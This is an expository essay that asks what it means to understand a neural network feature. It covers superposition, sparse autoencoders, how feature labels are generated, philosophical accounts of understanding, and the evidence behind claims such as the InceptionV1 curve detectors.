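# What counts as understanding a neural network's internal feature, and whether explanation provides it

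## Features inside a neural network and how they get their descriptions

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the field exists because people specify how a model learns, but not what it learns. Much of the work involves looking for small parts of a network that seem to stand for something, such as a London borough or a security flaw in computer code. Researchers call such a part a feature and attach a short description to it. It is an open question whether someone who has read the description understands the feature. The answer depends a good deal on what features are and where their descriptions come from.

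### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. Each layer in turn computes new lists from the previous ones, written a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾), and the model turns the final lists into probabilities for the next token. The numbers at a given layer for a given input are the network's activations.

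A neuron is a single unit in a layer, and it produces one of these numbers. The whole list also defines a point in a space with one axis per neuron, often several thousand in total. A direction in this activation space gives each neuron a weight, such as a large one for the first, a small one for the second and a negative one for the third. To find how far an activation a points along a direction v, one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products (vᵀa). A single neuron corresponds to a direction in which only that neuron has a nonzero weight.

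A single neuron can respond to several different things, so researchers can't assume that each neuron has one meaning. They call such neurons polysemantic. Neuroscientists once reported a "Jennifer Aniston neuron" in the human brain, but *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that the same cell also responded to pictures of Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*. The combinations can be much odder in artificial networks, where one neuron may respond to legal text, DNA sequences and Hebrew script.

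The usual explanation is superposition, which means that a network represents more properties than it has dimensions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, set out the standard model. Let f₁, f₂, … be the strengths of various properties in a text ("is written in French", "mentions a dog"), and give each property its own direction w₁, w₂, … in the layer. The activation is then the weighted sum

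h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d,

where h has only m numbers and m is smaller than d. A space of m dimensions has room for at most m directions at right angles to one another, so some of the d directions must overlap. A reading along one of them then picks up a little of its neighbours, which is called interference.

Properties can share numbers because most properties are absent from most texts. Suppose one property pushes a number up and another pushes it down. A positive value signals the first and a negative value the second, so problems arise only when both occur together. If both are rare enough, a simple nonlinear readout recovers them almost perfectly, whereas Shi and colleagues report that every linear readout leaves at least half of each property's variance unexplained.

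Superposition remains a hypothesis about real networks, and polysemantic neurons do not prove it. Suppose that two properties have directions at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Each neuron will respond to both properties even though their directions do not overlap. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the directions and what a decoder can recover from them, without reference to neurons. Evidence also suggests that researchers gave up on neurons too early. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons offer as sparse a set of units as the main alternative, the sparse autoencoder.

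### What a sparse autoencoder produces

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that researchers train on the activations of another network. Its encoder turns an activation a into a much longer list of numbers z, in which nearly every entry is zero. Each entry zᵢ belongs to a unit with a fixed direction dᵢ, and the decoder approximates a as â = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, usually with a constant added. One early SAE turned a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 units. Researchers treat these units as features and say that a feature "fires" on a token when its entry in z is high.

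What the training rewards matters for everything that follows. In its basic form the SAE minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …).

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, the second penalises the use of many units at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Neither term measures whether a person can make sense of a unit. The idea that sparse units will be understandable is a hypothesis, as Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*.

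The hypothesis does fairly well. David Chalmers, in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), mentions that just over half of London's 32 boroughs seem to have their own units in one such analysis. But he warns that not every feature will be a concept, and some features have boundaries that no human category would have. *DECODE* (2026) observed experts as they inspected SAE features. One expert found a feature that fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford". It seemed to cover every such word except "state", which activated a separate feature. Each description was accurate on its own, and the expert noticed the oddity only when comparing the two. The split is not necessarily an error by the standard of the training formula.

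### What researchers call a feature

SAE units are only one of the things that go by this name. Joshi and colleagues list four in current use:

- individual neurons, the early usage, which polysemantic neurons have made harder to defend;
- linear directions in activation space, along which the reading varies with some property of interest;
- dictionary elements, meaning the directions that an SAE learns, which is now the dominant usage;
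- circuit components, meaning the nodes of a small subnetwork that contributes causally to some behaviour.

All four are units inside the model that a researcher can act on. Joshi and colleagues themselves use a purely geometric definition, in which a feature is a subspace, and treat whether a given feature means anything as a separate empirical question.

A second ambiguity is more serious. Shi and colleagues use "feature" for a property of the text, such as being in French, while others use it for the thing in the network that responds to the property. A blog post, *What the hell is a representation anyway*, proposes resolving this with a distinction from philosophy between the content of a representation (what it is about) and its vehicle (what carries the content). The safest choice is to reserve "feature" for the vehicle, a unit inside the network that researchers study as if it stood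 for one property. This leaves open whether the unit does stand for that property.

Researchers can intervene on a feature by removing or increasing its activation, letting the rest of the network run, and observing what the model does. This is easy with an SAE because the decoder already supplies the direction in which to push, as *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) explains. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) gives an example with a feature described as "expressions of regret, mourning, and sadness". When the experimenters held this feature at a high value, a cheerful story about holiday activities became one full of regret. Interventions matter because, as Shi and colleagues caution, the network may make no use of a feature even when people can describe its firing pattern well.

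### How a feature gets its description

Papers often call the description an "explanation" or a "label". The common procedure for producing one is simple. Researchers run the model over a large collection of texts and record the feature's value at every token. They keep the passages in which the value is highest and mark the tokens on which the feature fired. They then show these passages to a person, or more often to another language model, with the request to say what the marked tokens have in common. Often they add a list of the words that the feature makes the model more likely to produce. The answer, usually a phrase of a few words, goes into a database under the feature's number. (In a newer method a model puts the feature's direction into words without seeing any example texts, as *Explaining SAE features with foreign natural language* describes.)

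There are too many neurons for people to examine most of them by hand. In November 2026, Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts such descriptions, announced on its blog, *The Residual Stream* (2026), that it had 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million explanations from its community. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) notes that the site does not date individual explanations and that the labels can change. In that study's hand check, 92% of the labels fitted the feature's top passages at least partly, but they did not reliably describe what the feature did on other inputs. This is unsurprising, because the labelling model had seen only top passages.

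The wording of the labelling prompt also affects the description. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) prompts the labelling model to find the most specific concept that the marked words share, and to name only something it can point to in those words. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) allows a wider range of labels. Its instructions distinguish a feature for X itself from a "say X" feature, which fires just before X appears, and require consistent evidence for the second kind of label because it makes the stronger claim. In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026), a renaming step that re-examined the passages where a feature fired often replaced a broad genre label with the name of a specific narrative operation, although the feature itself was unchanged.

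A short label can hide a lot about a unit, as two examples from Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, show. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) prints both with their evidence. One, in layer 31, is labelled "apology (sorry, apologies, apology)". Of its four sample passages, one contains "Sorry", another contains "good news/bad news", and the other two are about a person called Sami and a web page for members. The label seems to rest mainly on the words the unit promotes, including "sorry" and "apologies". The other unit, in layer 41, has nearly the same label, and its passages do contain the right words, but they use them differently. In one, the writer apologises for a month's delay. Another advises "Never apologize", and a third contains the fragment "an apology for the crueler", where "apology" probably has its older sense of a defence.

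### A feature that fires on "sorry" and "unfortunately"

Suppose, in an example adapted from Šekrst and Geld (2026), that an SAE yields a feature whose top passages include "Sorry, we are fully booked that evening", "Unfortunately, your application was not successful", and "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that". The marked tokens are "sorry" and "unfortunately". A labelling model processes the passages and outputs the label "apologies", which the database stores.

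At least three other descriptions fit the same passages: "the words *sorry* and *unfortunately*", "bad news follows", and "the model is softening its reply". The top passages can't distinguish the four descriptions because the words, the regret, the bad news and the gentle tone all appear together in them. Sentences that contain only some of these can. The table shows where the feature should fire under each description.

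| Sentence, and who writes it | The words | Apologies | Bad news follows | Softening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "How do you spell *sorry*?" (user) | yes | no | no | no |
| "I was wrong to shout at you." (user) | no | yes | no | no |
| "Sorry I'm late! I brought cake." (user) | yes | yes | no | no |
| "The committee read your proposal with interest, but" (user, pasting a letter) | no | no | yes | no |
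| "Good method, and you're very close. It's 12, though." (model) | no | no | arguably | yes |

The first description is a claim about words. A text search could do the same job as the feature and also check the claim.

Labelling a feature "apologies" makes a claim about meaning, which needs more evidence than a claim about words. *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting* (2026) uses a list of speech acts in which to apologise is to tell someone that one is sorry for having done something that caused them trouble or unhappiness. By this definition, "Unfortunately, it rained" is not an apology, but "I was wrong to shout at you" can be one, even though it contains neither "unfortunately" nor "sorry". *AIPsy-Affect* (2026) points out a similar problem in research on emotion in language models. If every test sentence about devastation contains the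 word "devastated", researchers can't tell a feature for the emotion from a feature for the word. To distinguish them, researchers need sentences that convey the emotion without using the word.

In ordinary chatbot replies, apology wording usually comes with an actual apology, so a feature for one is easily mistaken for a feature for the other. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) reports a hand check of a small sample of 60 replies that contained apology wording, and 88.3% of them were real apologies (95% interval 77.8% to 94.2%). Apologies are less closely tied to bad news. Among the real apologies, 56.6% came with only a refusal or a non-answer, and 43.4% accompanied a substantive answer. A feature for apologies and a feature for coming disappointment would therefore often activate on different replies.

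The description "bad news follows" is a claim about later text. It resembles the "say X" labels, except that bad news has no fixed vocabulary and may be several words away. A labelling model instructed to name something in the marked tokens could hardly produce this description, even if it were correct.

The fourth description differs most from the others because it concerns what the model is doing. It implies that the feature plays some part in how the model composes an answer, and that it should not activate when a user writes "sorry". There is some reason to take this description seriously. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) studied replies to users who disputed a model's claim, and found explicit apologies in 22.5% of replies to mild challenges and 42.4% of replies to strong ones, without a matching rise in changes of position. The apologies worked mainly as social repair.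 But this pattern in finished replies does not establish that any one feature produces it. Establishing that would require an intervention, such as removing the feature and checking whether the model's corrections become blunter. Turning the feature up would be less informative, since frequent use of "sorry" in the output might result under any of the four descriptions.

All four can also be true together. The feature might fire on two words, in replies where those words usually express an apology, because the model has learned to soften bad news. Someone who knew only the first of these facts could still correctly predict, for most texts, where the feature will fire. Which of these facts would a person have to know, and in what way, to understand the feature?

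## What it is to understand something

Someone who looks up the "apologies" feature in a database may learn that it fired on the word "Unfortunately" in a particular refusal. They then know that it fired, but understanding why takes more. Grimm's *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes* describes a view, dating back at least to Aristotle, that people who know an eclipse occurred come to understand why it occurred when they learn its cause. The feature might have fired because of the word itself or because of the refusal that the word introduces.

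A person can understand why a feature fired on one occasion without understanding the feature. Philosophers use the term objectual understanding for a grasp of a whole thing or subject, such as first-order logic or the US Civil War. *Explicating objectual understanding* defines it in terms of a theory of the subject. The person must be sufficiently committed to the theory, and she understands the subject better the more she can use the theory, the better it fits the facts, and the better justified she is in accepting it. She might meet one of these criteria well and another badly, for example if she has excellent reasons to accept a theory that she can barely use.

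A person can know that a feature stands for apologies because a reliable colleague told her. To understand the feature through that description, she would also need some idea of how the feature's behaviour across many texts is connected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Understanding* (2021) uses the example of a map of Midtown Manhattan. The map helps people understand how the streets are laid out, but the streets are what they come to understand, and the map only represents them. A feature's description likewise represents the feature. Readers already understand the word "apologies" and can easily mistake this for understanding the feature.

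### Knowing the right explanation

The philosopher Carl Hempel thought that philosophers of science did not need a theory of understanding. On his model, to explain an event is to derive a statement of it from general laws and initial conditions. For example, we can derive that a metal bar rusted from what it is made of, the moisture in the air and a law that connects these with rust. Whether the derivation succeeds does not depend on how anyone feels about it. Hempel wrote that expressions such as "comprehensible" refer to "the psychological or pragmatic aspects of explanation" and do not belong to the vocabulary of logic (quoted in de Jong and De Haro 2025, *Technological Understanding*). Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, summarise his position as the view that understanding is merely a psychological by-product of scientific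 activity.

Hempel had a point, because bad explanations can be very satisfying. Conspiracy theories give many people a rich sense of understanding, and people tend to overrate their grasp of everyday devices such as bicycles. A tidy label for a feature, such as "apologies", may well have the same effect. But this is only a reason to distrust the feeling. Michael Friedman replied in 1974 that knowledge has a psychological side too, since it involves belief, yet hardly anyone concludes that knowledge is merely subjective. Henk de Regt later argued, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, that a person can have either the feeling or the understanding without the other. That seems to answer Hempel, but it leaves open what understanding is.

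The simplest proposal is that a person understands something when she has an explanation of the kind Hempel described. On what de Jong and De Haro call the typical account, a scientist understands a phenomenon if and only if an adequate theoretical explanation of it is accessible to her. Kareem Khalifa takes access to mean knowledge, so to understand is to know a correct explanation. On his view, once philosophers have good theories of explanation and knowledge, they don't need a separate theory of understanding. Michael Strevens requires the person to grasp how the explanation works. She must see that the event follows deductively from the premises and, in an argument of the right sort, this relation mirrors how the causes produced the event.

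Bradford Skow gives a counterexample to the idea that knowing an explanation is enough for understanding. Someone can know that litmus paper turned red because somebody dipped it in acid, and still not understand why it turned red, since she doesn't know how acid does this. Critics reply that this standard would rule out most everyday understanding. A cook who knows he is chopping onions surely understands why his eyes are watering, even if he doesn't know the chemistry. Others grant the cook some understanding, though perhaps not much.

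Understanding does seem to come in degrees, but that doesn't tell us what the person with the litmus paper would need in order to understand more. If she needs another fact about the dye's chemistry, she could learn that by rote too, and we could still doubt that she understood. This is the main reason to think that understanding involves being able to use the facts.

### Understanding as something a person can do

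Alison Hills illustrates the point with someone who accepts on another person's word that it is right to give to charity because we owe assistance to the very needy, but who has only a dim sense of how the two claims are related. Hills says this person lacks "cognitive control", an ability to manipulate the relationship and draw a variety of inferences from it. Suppose a colleague says that the apology feature fired because the model was refusing a request. A person with cognitive control could infer that the feature would not have fired had the model complied, and she could give the same kind of explanation for a refusal she had never seen.

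Writers in this tradition usually count constructing explanations, drawing conclusions and answering questions among the abilities that make up understanding. Sullivan, in *Understanding*, argues that ordinary knowledge involves the same kind of abilities, and that they don't make understanding a form of practical know-how. For instance, knowing that a traffic light is red requires being able to get the colour right when it changes. If she is correct, Hills has described what it is like to know an explanation well, and Khalifa's view still stands. The dispute matters more for how philosophers classify understanding than for deciding whether a given person understands a given feature, because on either view someone who can't draw the inferences falls short of understanding it.

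De Regt, at first with Dennis Dieks, looked for the relevant ability in the use of theories. On his account, scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if it has an explanation that rests on an intelligible theory and meets the basic standards of empirical adequacy and internal consistency. A theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can "recognise qualitatively characteristic consequences" of it "without performing exact calculations". Someone with an intelligible theory of the apology feature could say, without running the model or knowing the exact values, that the feature should fire more strongly on a flat refusal than on a friendly reminder.

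Krenn and colleagues adopted this account because it lets an outsider test whether scientists understand an idea by looking at what they can do with it. They contrast understanding with using an oracle that correctly predicts the outcome of every particle physics experiment. Physicists would be delighted to have the oracle but would still want to know how it reached its predictions.

Mieke Boon argues that the test is too narrow. In her view, a theory is intelligible to people who can use it in reasoning to solve relevant problems, and recognising its qualitative consequences is only one way of doing that. A more serious worry is that the two criteria don't require the theory to be true, which De Regt accepts. He and Victor Gijsbers have claimed that the chemists who explained burning by the release of phlogiston, a substance that does not exist, understood combustion. Many philosophers would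 treat that result as a refutation of the criteria.

### Understanding as compression

In *Understanding as Compression*, Wilkenfeld compares himself with his logic students. Just after cramming for an exam, they could perhaps recite more facts about first-order logic than he could, including a derivation of 20 or 30 steps that he has never memorised. But he can rebuild the derivation from some basic facts and rules he remembers, and he proposes that understanding consists in being able to do this. On his account, one person understands an object better than another, in a given context, to the extent that she can generate more information of the kind useful in that context from an accurate and shorter description. She must also have some idea of which information is relevant.

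To measure how short a description is, Wilkenfeld borrows the idea of minimum description length. One adds the length of a general hypothesis H to the length of the data D as described with the help of that hypothesis, and looks for the smallest total:

L(H) + L(D | H).

The rule "it alternates, starting with 0" gives nearly all the information needed to reproduce a long sequence of alternating 0s and 1s. For the apology feature, D could be its value at each of a million tokens. Someone could store every value, or write "fires on apologies" and list only the exceptions, which become fewer as the description improves.

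One advantage of this account is that we can use it to compare how well different people understand something, which makes it well suited to cases like the litmus paper. Wilkenfeld's six-year-old daughter understands why he was late when he tells her that a meeting ran long. His spouse, who has sat through such meetings, can generate much more from the same sentence and understands his lateness better.

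A person can have a compressed version of some data, such as a zip file, without understanding the data any better. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann 2026) makes a similar point with a case from astronomy. Kepler reduced Tycho Brahe's records of the planets to three laws, which greatly advanced understanding. A stenographer could also have shortened the records by rewriting them in shorthand, but would have understood the heavens no better than before. Wilkenfeld anticipates part of this objection, conceding that not every compression helps. He replies that his account concerns what a person could actually use to reconstruct the information. Memorising patterns of symbols works well for a computer, but it would be very surprising if a person could store a proof that way.

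The reply handles the zip file but works less well against the stenographer, because shorthand is a human skill and people can read it back. Queloz and Beckmann's own view seems more plausible. They argue that understanding a domain means having a mental model of how its parts depend on one another. Such a model lets a person predict much of what happens in the domain, so she doesn't need to store that information separately. Compression is then a consequence of understanding, which explains why the two so often occur together and why compression can occur without understanding.

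### Whether understanding requires truth

Someone who thinks lightning burned down her house, when faulty wiring did, does not understand why it burned down. Understanding why something happened seems to require getting at least the main cause right. This requirement is harder to defend for understanding a whole subject, called objectual understanding, so the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* discusses the two kinds separately and considers weaker and more moderate versions of the requirement for objectual understanding.

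Elgin (2023), in *An Anatomy of Understanding*, argues that objectual understanding cannot consist only of true beliefs, because science provides understanding of its subjects with the help of models, idealisations and distortions. The ideal gas law, for example, treats a gas as if no long-range forces acted between its molecules. Elsewhere she compares such falsehoods to a paint sample that gives customers access to jonquil yellow even though it is slightly off the official shade. Not every convenient falsehood will do, however. Gordon (2019), in *Elgin on understanding*, points out that on Elgin's view a person must also have a certain kind of know-how to count as grasping the subject.

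Strevens thinks the ideal gas law helps for a different reason. The law falsely sets the long-range forces to zero, and this correctly indicates that they make no difference to the behaviour scientists want to explain. Angela Potochnik, who sides with Elgin, holds that scientists pick out some causal patterns and misrepresent the messy system as a whole. They may disagree partly because they want to explain different things. Strevens has in mind the fact that a gas expanded, while Potochnik has in mind the concrete behaviour of a particular gas in its container.

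The choice of question matters just as much for features. "This feature stands for apologies" is almost certainly an idealisation, since other features with overlapping directions will interfere with its readings. The interference probably makes no difference if someone asks why the feature fired on "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", but it may be the whole answer if they ask why the feature fired faintly on a recipe for soup. Another way to put this uses Finnur Dellsén's account, on which scientists understand a phenomenon by modelling what depends on what. *Understanding biology in the age of artificial intelligence* (Lawrence, El-Shazly and colleagues, 2024) explains that a model can be accurate about the dependencies it includes, and it can be comprehensive, but improving one of these may worsen the other.

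Philosophers also disagree about whether a person can understand something by luck. Duncan Pritchard imagines someone who wants to know why a house burned down and happens to consult the only accurate source among many that are plausible but wrong. He argues that she can come to understand why it burned down, even though she was too lucky to count as knowing why. Someone who looks up a feature in a database full of unreliable labels and happens to find a good one is in much the same position. Pritchard is stricter about accounts that are true by accident, such as a story that someone invented to deceive her but that turns out to be right. A labelling model's lucky guess would probably fall into this second category.

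**Neural networks as idealised models.** Scientists increasingly use neural networks to study the world. Emily Sullivan's *Understanding from machine learning models* (2022) treats deep networks as similar to highly idealised scientific models. On this view, they can provide "how-possibly" explanations, which identify possible causes of a phenomenon but not necessarily the actual ones. Will Fleisher's *Understanding, idealization, and explainable AI* (2022) describes researchers' explanations of the networks as models of models. If so, an explanation may idealise a network much as the gas law idealises a gas.

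Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, write this chain as f ← h\* ← g\*, where f is the true pattern in nature, h\* is a network that approximates it and g\* is an explanation of the network. Scientists can check that the network is reliable, meaning that its predictions match what happens, and that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it correctly describes what the network does. Oh and Jin argue that even perfect reliability and perfect faithfulness together would not justify a claim about how the phenomenon works.

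One of Oh and Jin's examples comes from networks that learned to detect a respiratory infection in chest X-rays. Faithful explanations showed that the networks relied partly on laterality markers, which label left and right on an image. These markers were informative only because the positive and negative images came from different sources, and the networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals. The explanations didn't distinguish the markers from real signs of disease. Better testing would have caught this mistake, so Oh and Jin also imagine two networks that match nature on every possible input, only one of which has the same internal structure as the phenomenon. Both are perfectly reliable and can have perfectly faithful explanations, so a scientist can't use reliability or faithfulness to determine which network she has.

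They therefore deny that the chain can establish how a phenomenon actually works. But they accept that it can contribute to how-possibly explanations, or to a modest objectual understanding, if independent theory or experiments support what the explanation suggests.

This conclusion is about the phenomenon that a network models. A faithful account of the apology feature would not, by itself, show how apologies work between people. But someone who wants to understand the feature is asking about the network, so a faithful explanation addresses her question. A similar gap can still exist inside the network, because different computations could make two features fire on exactly the same texts.

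### A reciter and a simplifier

An example with two invented people shows where these accounts disagree. Suppose the apology feature adds up two signals from earlier layers, one for the words "sorry" and "unfortunately" and one for unwelcome content in a reply the model is writing. It fires strongly when both are present and weakly when only one is. When it fires, softer wording becomes more likely in the rest of the reply.

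The reciter has memorized this account from a trustworthy colleague. Asked whether the feature will fire strongly when a user types "How do you spell *sorry*?", she can only repeat the account, although the answer follows from it in one step. The simplifier has never heard the account. She thinks of the feature as a switch that comes on when the model apologizes for bad news. Her picture is inaccurate, because the feature can also fire weakly. But she correctly says that the spelling question won't make it fire strongly, that a polite refusal will, and that removing the feature should make refusals blunter.

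Hills, Strevens, and de Regt and Dieks would all say that the reciter doesn't understand the feature, because she can't see what follows from her own account. Wilkenfeld describes a similar real case, a fellow graduate student who memorised an entire proof for an exam and would have been lost if he had forgotten a step. Khalifa's view looks more generous to her, because she has a correct explanation from a reliable source. He could answer that she knows the sentences are true without knowing the explanation they express. That answer is reasonable, but it treats her inability to draw inferences as the evidence that she lacks this knowledge, which leaves little difference between his view and the ability views. There is also a practical reason to favour the ability views. Queloz and Beckmann suggest that people have a concept of understanding largely because it helps them judge whom to rely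 on in unfamiliar conditions, and the reciter can't help with anything beyond the sentences she has memorised.

The accounts are more evenly divided over whether the simplifier understands the feature. She does well by de Regt and Dieks's standard of intelligibility, and her picture seems to be the kind of useful falsehood Elgin has in mind. Hills, who holds that understanding why something is so requires truth, would hesitate to say that she understands. On Strevens's view, it depends on what is being explained. The weak firings make no difference to why the feature fires on a refusal, but they matter a great deal to why its value on the spelling question is low rather than zero.

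The simplifier probably understands the feature better than the reciter, as long as she knows roughly where her picture stops working. If she took the switch literally, her picture would be an ordinary mistake, and she might waste a week looking for the threshold at which the switch flips.

The accounts ask for quite different things from a person who says "this feature stands for apologies":

| Account | What the person would need | Does it have to be true? |
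| --- | --- | --- |
| Hempel | A sound explanation of the firing; whether she finds it illuminating is a question for psychologists | It must be open to objective test |
| Khalifa | Knowledge of a correct explanation of why the feature fires | Yes |
| Strevens | A grasp of how the firing follows from its causes | Yes, apart from details that make no difference |
| De Regt and Dieks | A theory of the feature that lets her say roughly what it will do, without running the model | It must fit the observations and be consistent |
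| Hills | The ability to explain new firings and to infer what would happen if the apology were absent | Yes |
| Wilkenfeld | A short summary from which she can rebuild much of the feature's behaviour | It must be accurate, though he leaves open how strictly |
| Elgin | An account that brings out what matters about the feature, and the know-how to use it | Only true enough for the purpose |

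## What researchers require before they call a feature understood

Interpretability researchers tend to ask what evidence a claim about a feature needs, whereas philosophers who write about understanding mostly ask what a person must grasp. The researchers' standards range from lax to nearly unattainable. The weakest only requires a researcher to describe the feature. Predicting where the feature will fire is harder, and intervening on it to get the change in output that the description implies is harder still. If she knows how the feature works, she should also be able to rebuild it. The strictest standard requires her to prove that her account guarantees some level of performance.

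Many features in public databases have only a description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, compare counting and categorising features with the work of a biologist who names every species of beetle in an ecosystem without learning how they evolved or interact. A list of names doesn't explain anything by itself, and neither does a feature label such as "apologies", though biologists could hardly have worked out how species evolve without lists of species.

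### Six claims about a feature

Shi and colleagues distinguish six claims a researcher might make about a property of the text and the feature that is supposed to represent it. Each claim needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What the evidence must show | In the case of "apologies" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Representation | Some decoder estimates the property better from the layer's activations than a predictor that ignores them | A classifier that reads the activations beats one that knows only how common apologies are |
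| Accessibility | A decoder of a stated type recovers the property to within a stated error | A linear decoder recovers it with an R² of, say, 0.9 |
| Identification | The method finds the network's own direction for the property | The SAE's direction for apologies is the network's, and not a fragment or a blend |
| Functional substitution | The model behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces the activations | Replies stay the same when the SAE's output replaces the layer |
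| Causal deployment | Intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway | Refusals become blunter without the feature, because later layers no longer receive its signal |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts the results of changes to which nobody fitted it | The account correctly predicts what happens when the word "sorry" stays but the signal for bad news disappears |

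R² is 1 minus the decoder's mean squared error divided by the variance of the property. A value of 1 means perfect recovery, and a value of 0 means the decoder does no better than always guessing the average.

The result can depend heavily on the type of decoder. When two rare properties share a single number, as in the earlier example of superposition, the best linear decoder reaches an R² of only 0.5 for each. If each property occurs in 1% of texts, a simple nonlinear decoder reaches about 0.99. A researcher who tried only the linear decoder might conclude that the layer holds little information about either property.

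Shi and colleagues warn that establishing one of the six claims does not necessarily establish the others. A decoder might recover apologies accurately even though nobody has identified the network's direction for them. A reconstruction might preserve the model's replies but produce them by a different computation. A later layer may use a property without recovering its value to the stated tolerance. Researchers therefore have to test each claim they want to make.

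A description names the property that the six claims are about, but is not itself one of them. A prediction score measures how well that name fits the firing pattern. Saying that a feature *stands for* apologies claims more. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adopt three conditions for this from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and the activations must be able to misrepresent. To test for misrepresentation, a researcher could copy the activations from an apology into the model while it processes a complaint. If the feature stands for apologies, the model should become more likely to respond as if the customer had apologized.

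### The case for curve detectors

The best-known early attempt to meet a strong standard concerned ten neurons in InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, claimed that each of these neurons detects curves at a particular orientation, with a radius of around 60 pixels. Nobody had trained the network to find curves, and many researchers doubted that neurons tracked anything so easy to name. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments:

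1. They generated images that made a neuron fire as strongly as possible, and the images reliably contained curves. This is causal evidence, since the procedure adds something to an image only if it makes the neuron fire more.
2. The photographs that made a neuron fire strongly contained curves at the expected orientation. Those that made it fire moderately tended to contain flawed or tilted ones.
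3. The neurons responded as expected to drawings of curves with various orientations, curvatures and backgrounds. They did not fire strongly for straight lines or sharp corners.
4. When the researchers rotated a photograph, one neuron gradually stopped firing and the neuron for the next orientation started. Together the neurons covered all 360 degrees.
5. The weights leading into the neurons revealed an algorithm. Each neuron receives positive weights from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer, arranged along the path of the curve, and negative weights from detectors for the opposite orientation.
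6. Units in later layers that take input from the curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and other curved shapes, and they use the input in the way one would expect.
7. The researchers set all the weights of a small network by hand, following the algorithm they had found, and got neurons that behaved much like the originals.

The follow-up article *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) separated three things people might mean when they say a neuron detects curves: that curves themselves cause it to fire, rather than something that usually accompanies curves; that it responds to curves of many sizes, colours and textures; and that it has no other meaningful function. The article defended all three claims and also argued that the ten neurons together cover every orientation.

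The claim that the neurons have no other function was the hardest to establish. Neuron 3b:379 fired in 11% of cases, usually weakly, and many of the images that made it fire most strongly showed clocks. To check that it wasn't a clock detector, the researchers traced which parts of each image had contributed to the firing, and found that the curves had. Nick Cammarata also sorted more than 800 image patches by hand into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images, without seeing how strongly the neuron had fired on each. The patches that made it fire strongly were reliably curves.

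The weak firings were far more common, and many came from patches that Cammarata had labelled as unrelated. When the researchers weighted each firing by its strength, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total. They attributed the rest to noise and labelling errors, and had some evidence for this, because their visualisations revealed faint curves in many of the patches Cammarata had rejected. (After hundreds of images he had begun to see afterimages of curves, so he could no longer fully trust what he saw.) Since 55% is not an overwhelming share, someone who distrusted the visualisations could reasonably doubt that the neuron responds only to curves.

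Some simple drawn curves made neuron 3b:379 fire 24 standard deviations above its average, but barely perceptible changes to a drawing could change its firing by several standard deviations. Someone who knows that 3b:379 detects curves can therefore predict roughly when it will fire, but not how strongly.

For the seventh argument, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) wrote a short Python program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers, then showed drawn curves to both this network and the original. *Curve Circuits* reports that the program's neurons approximate the original ones across a range of curve radii and orientations.

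Writing the weights for a working copy of a curve detector is a harder test than predicting when the detector will fire. Someone who has looked at enough examples can make the prediction without knowing how the detector works, but she can't write the weights. If the researchers' account had left out a necessary step, the copy would probably have failed. However, a working copy shows only that the algorithm is *one* way to detect curves. The evidence that InceptionV1 uses this algorithm comes from reading the trained weights, and the researchers admitted that they did not understand what many of the smaller weights do. They also could not rule out a rare second kind of image that makes the neurons fire.

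Olah and colleagues propose a test that addresses this weakness. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change if she edits its weights. Their group tried such an edit on a different circuit, one for animal heads. After they removed the unit for right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified right-facing animals.

### How far language models have got

A curve has a radius and an angle, so a researcher can draw thousands of curves and know in advance how a curve detector should respond to each. Apologies have no comparable parameters, so researchers can write some that avoid the usual words but can't systematically cover the whole range. The apology feature would also be much further from the input than the curve detectors are, so researchers would have many more layers to trace.

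Researchers have gathered some of the required evidence for features in language models. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken and colleagues examined a feature for Arabic script in a one-layer language model. They found that it fired mainly on Arabic script, that it made Arabic text more likely in the output, and that a similar feature arose in a second model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) traced chains of features in a commercial model. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced the features for Texas with features for California, it answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used those features to produce its answer, although the researchers reported that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

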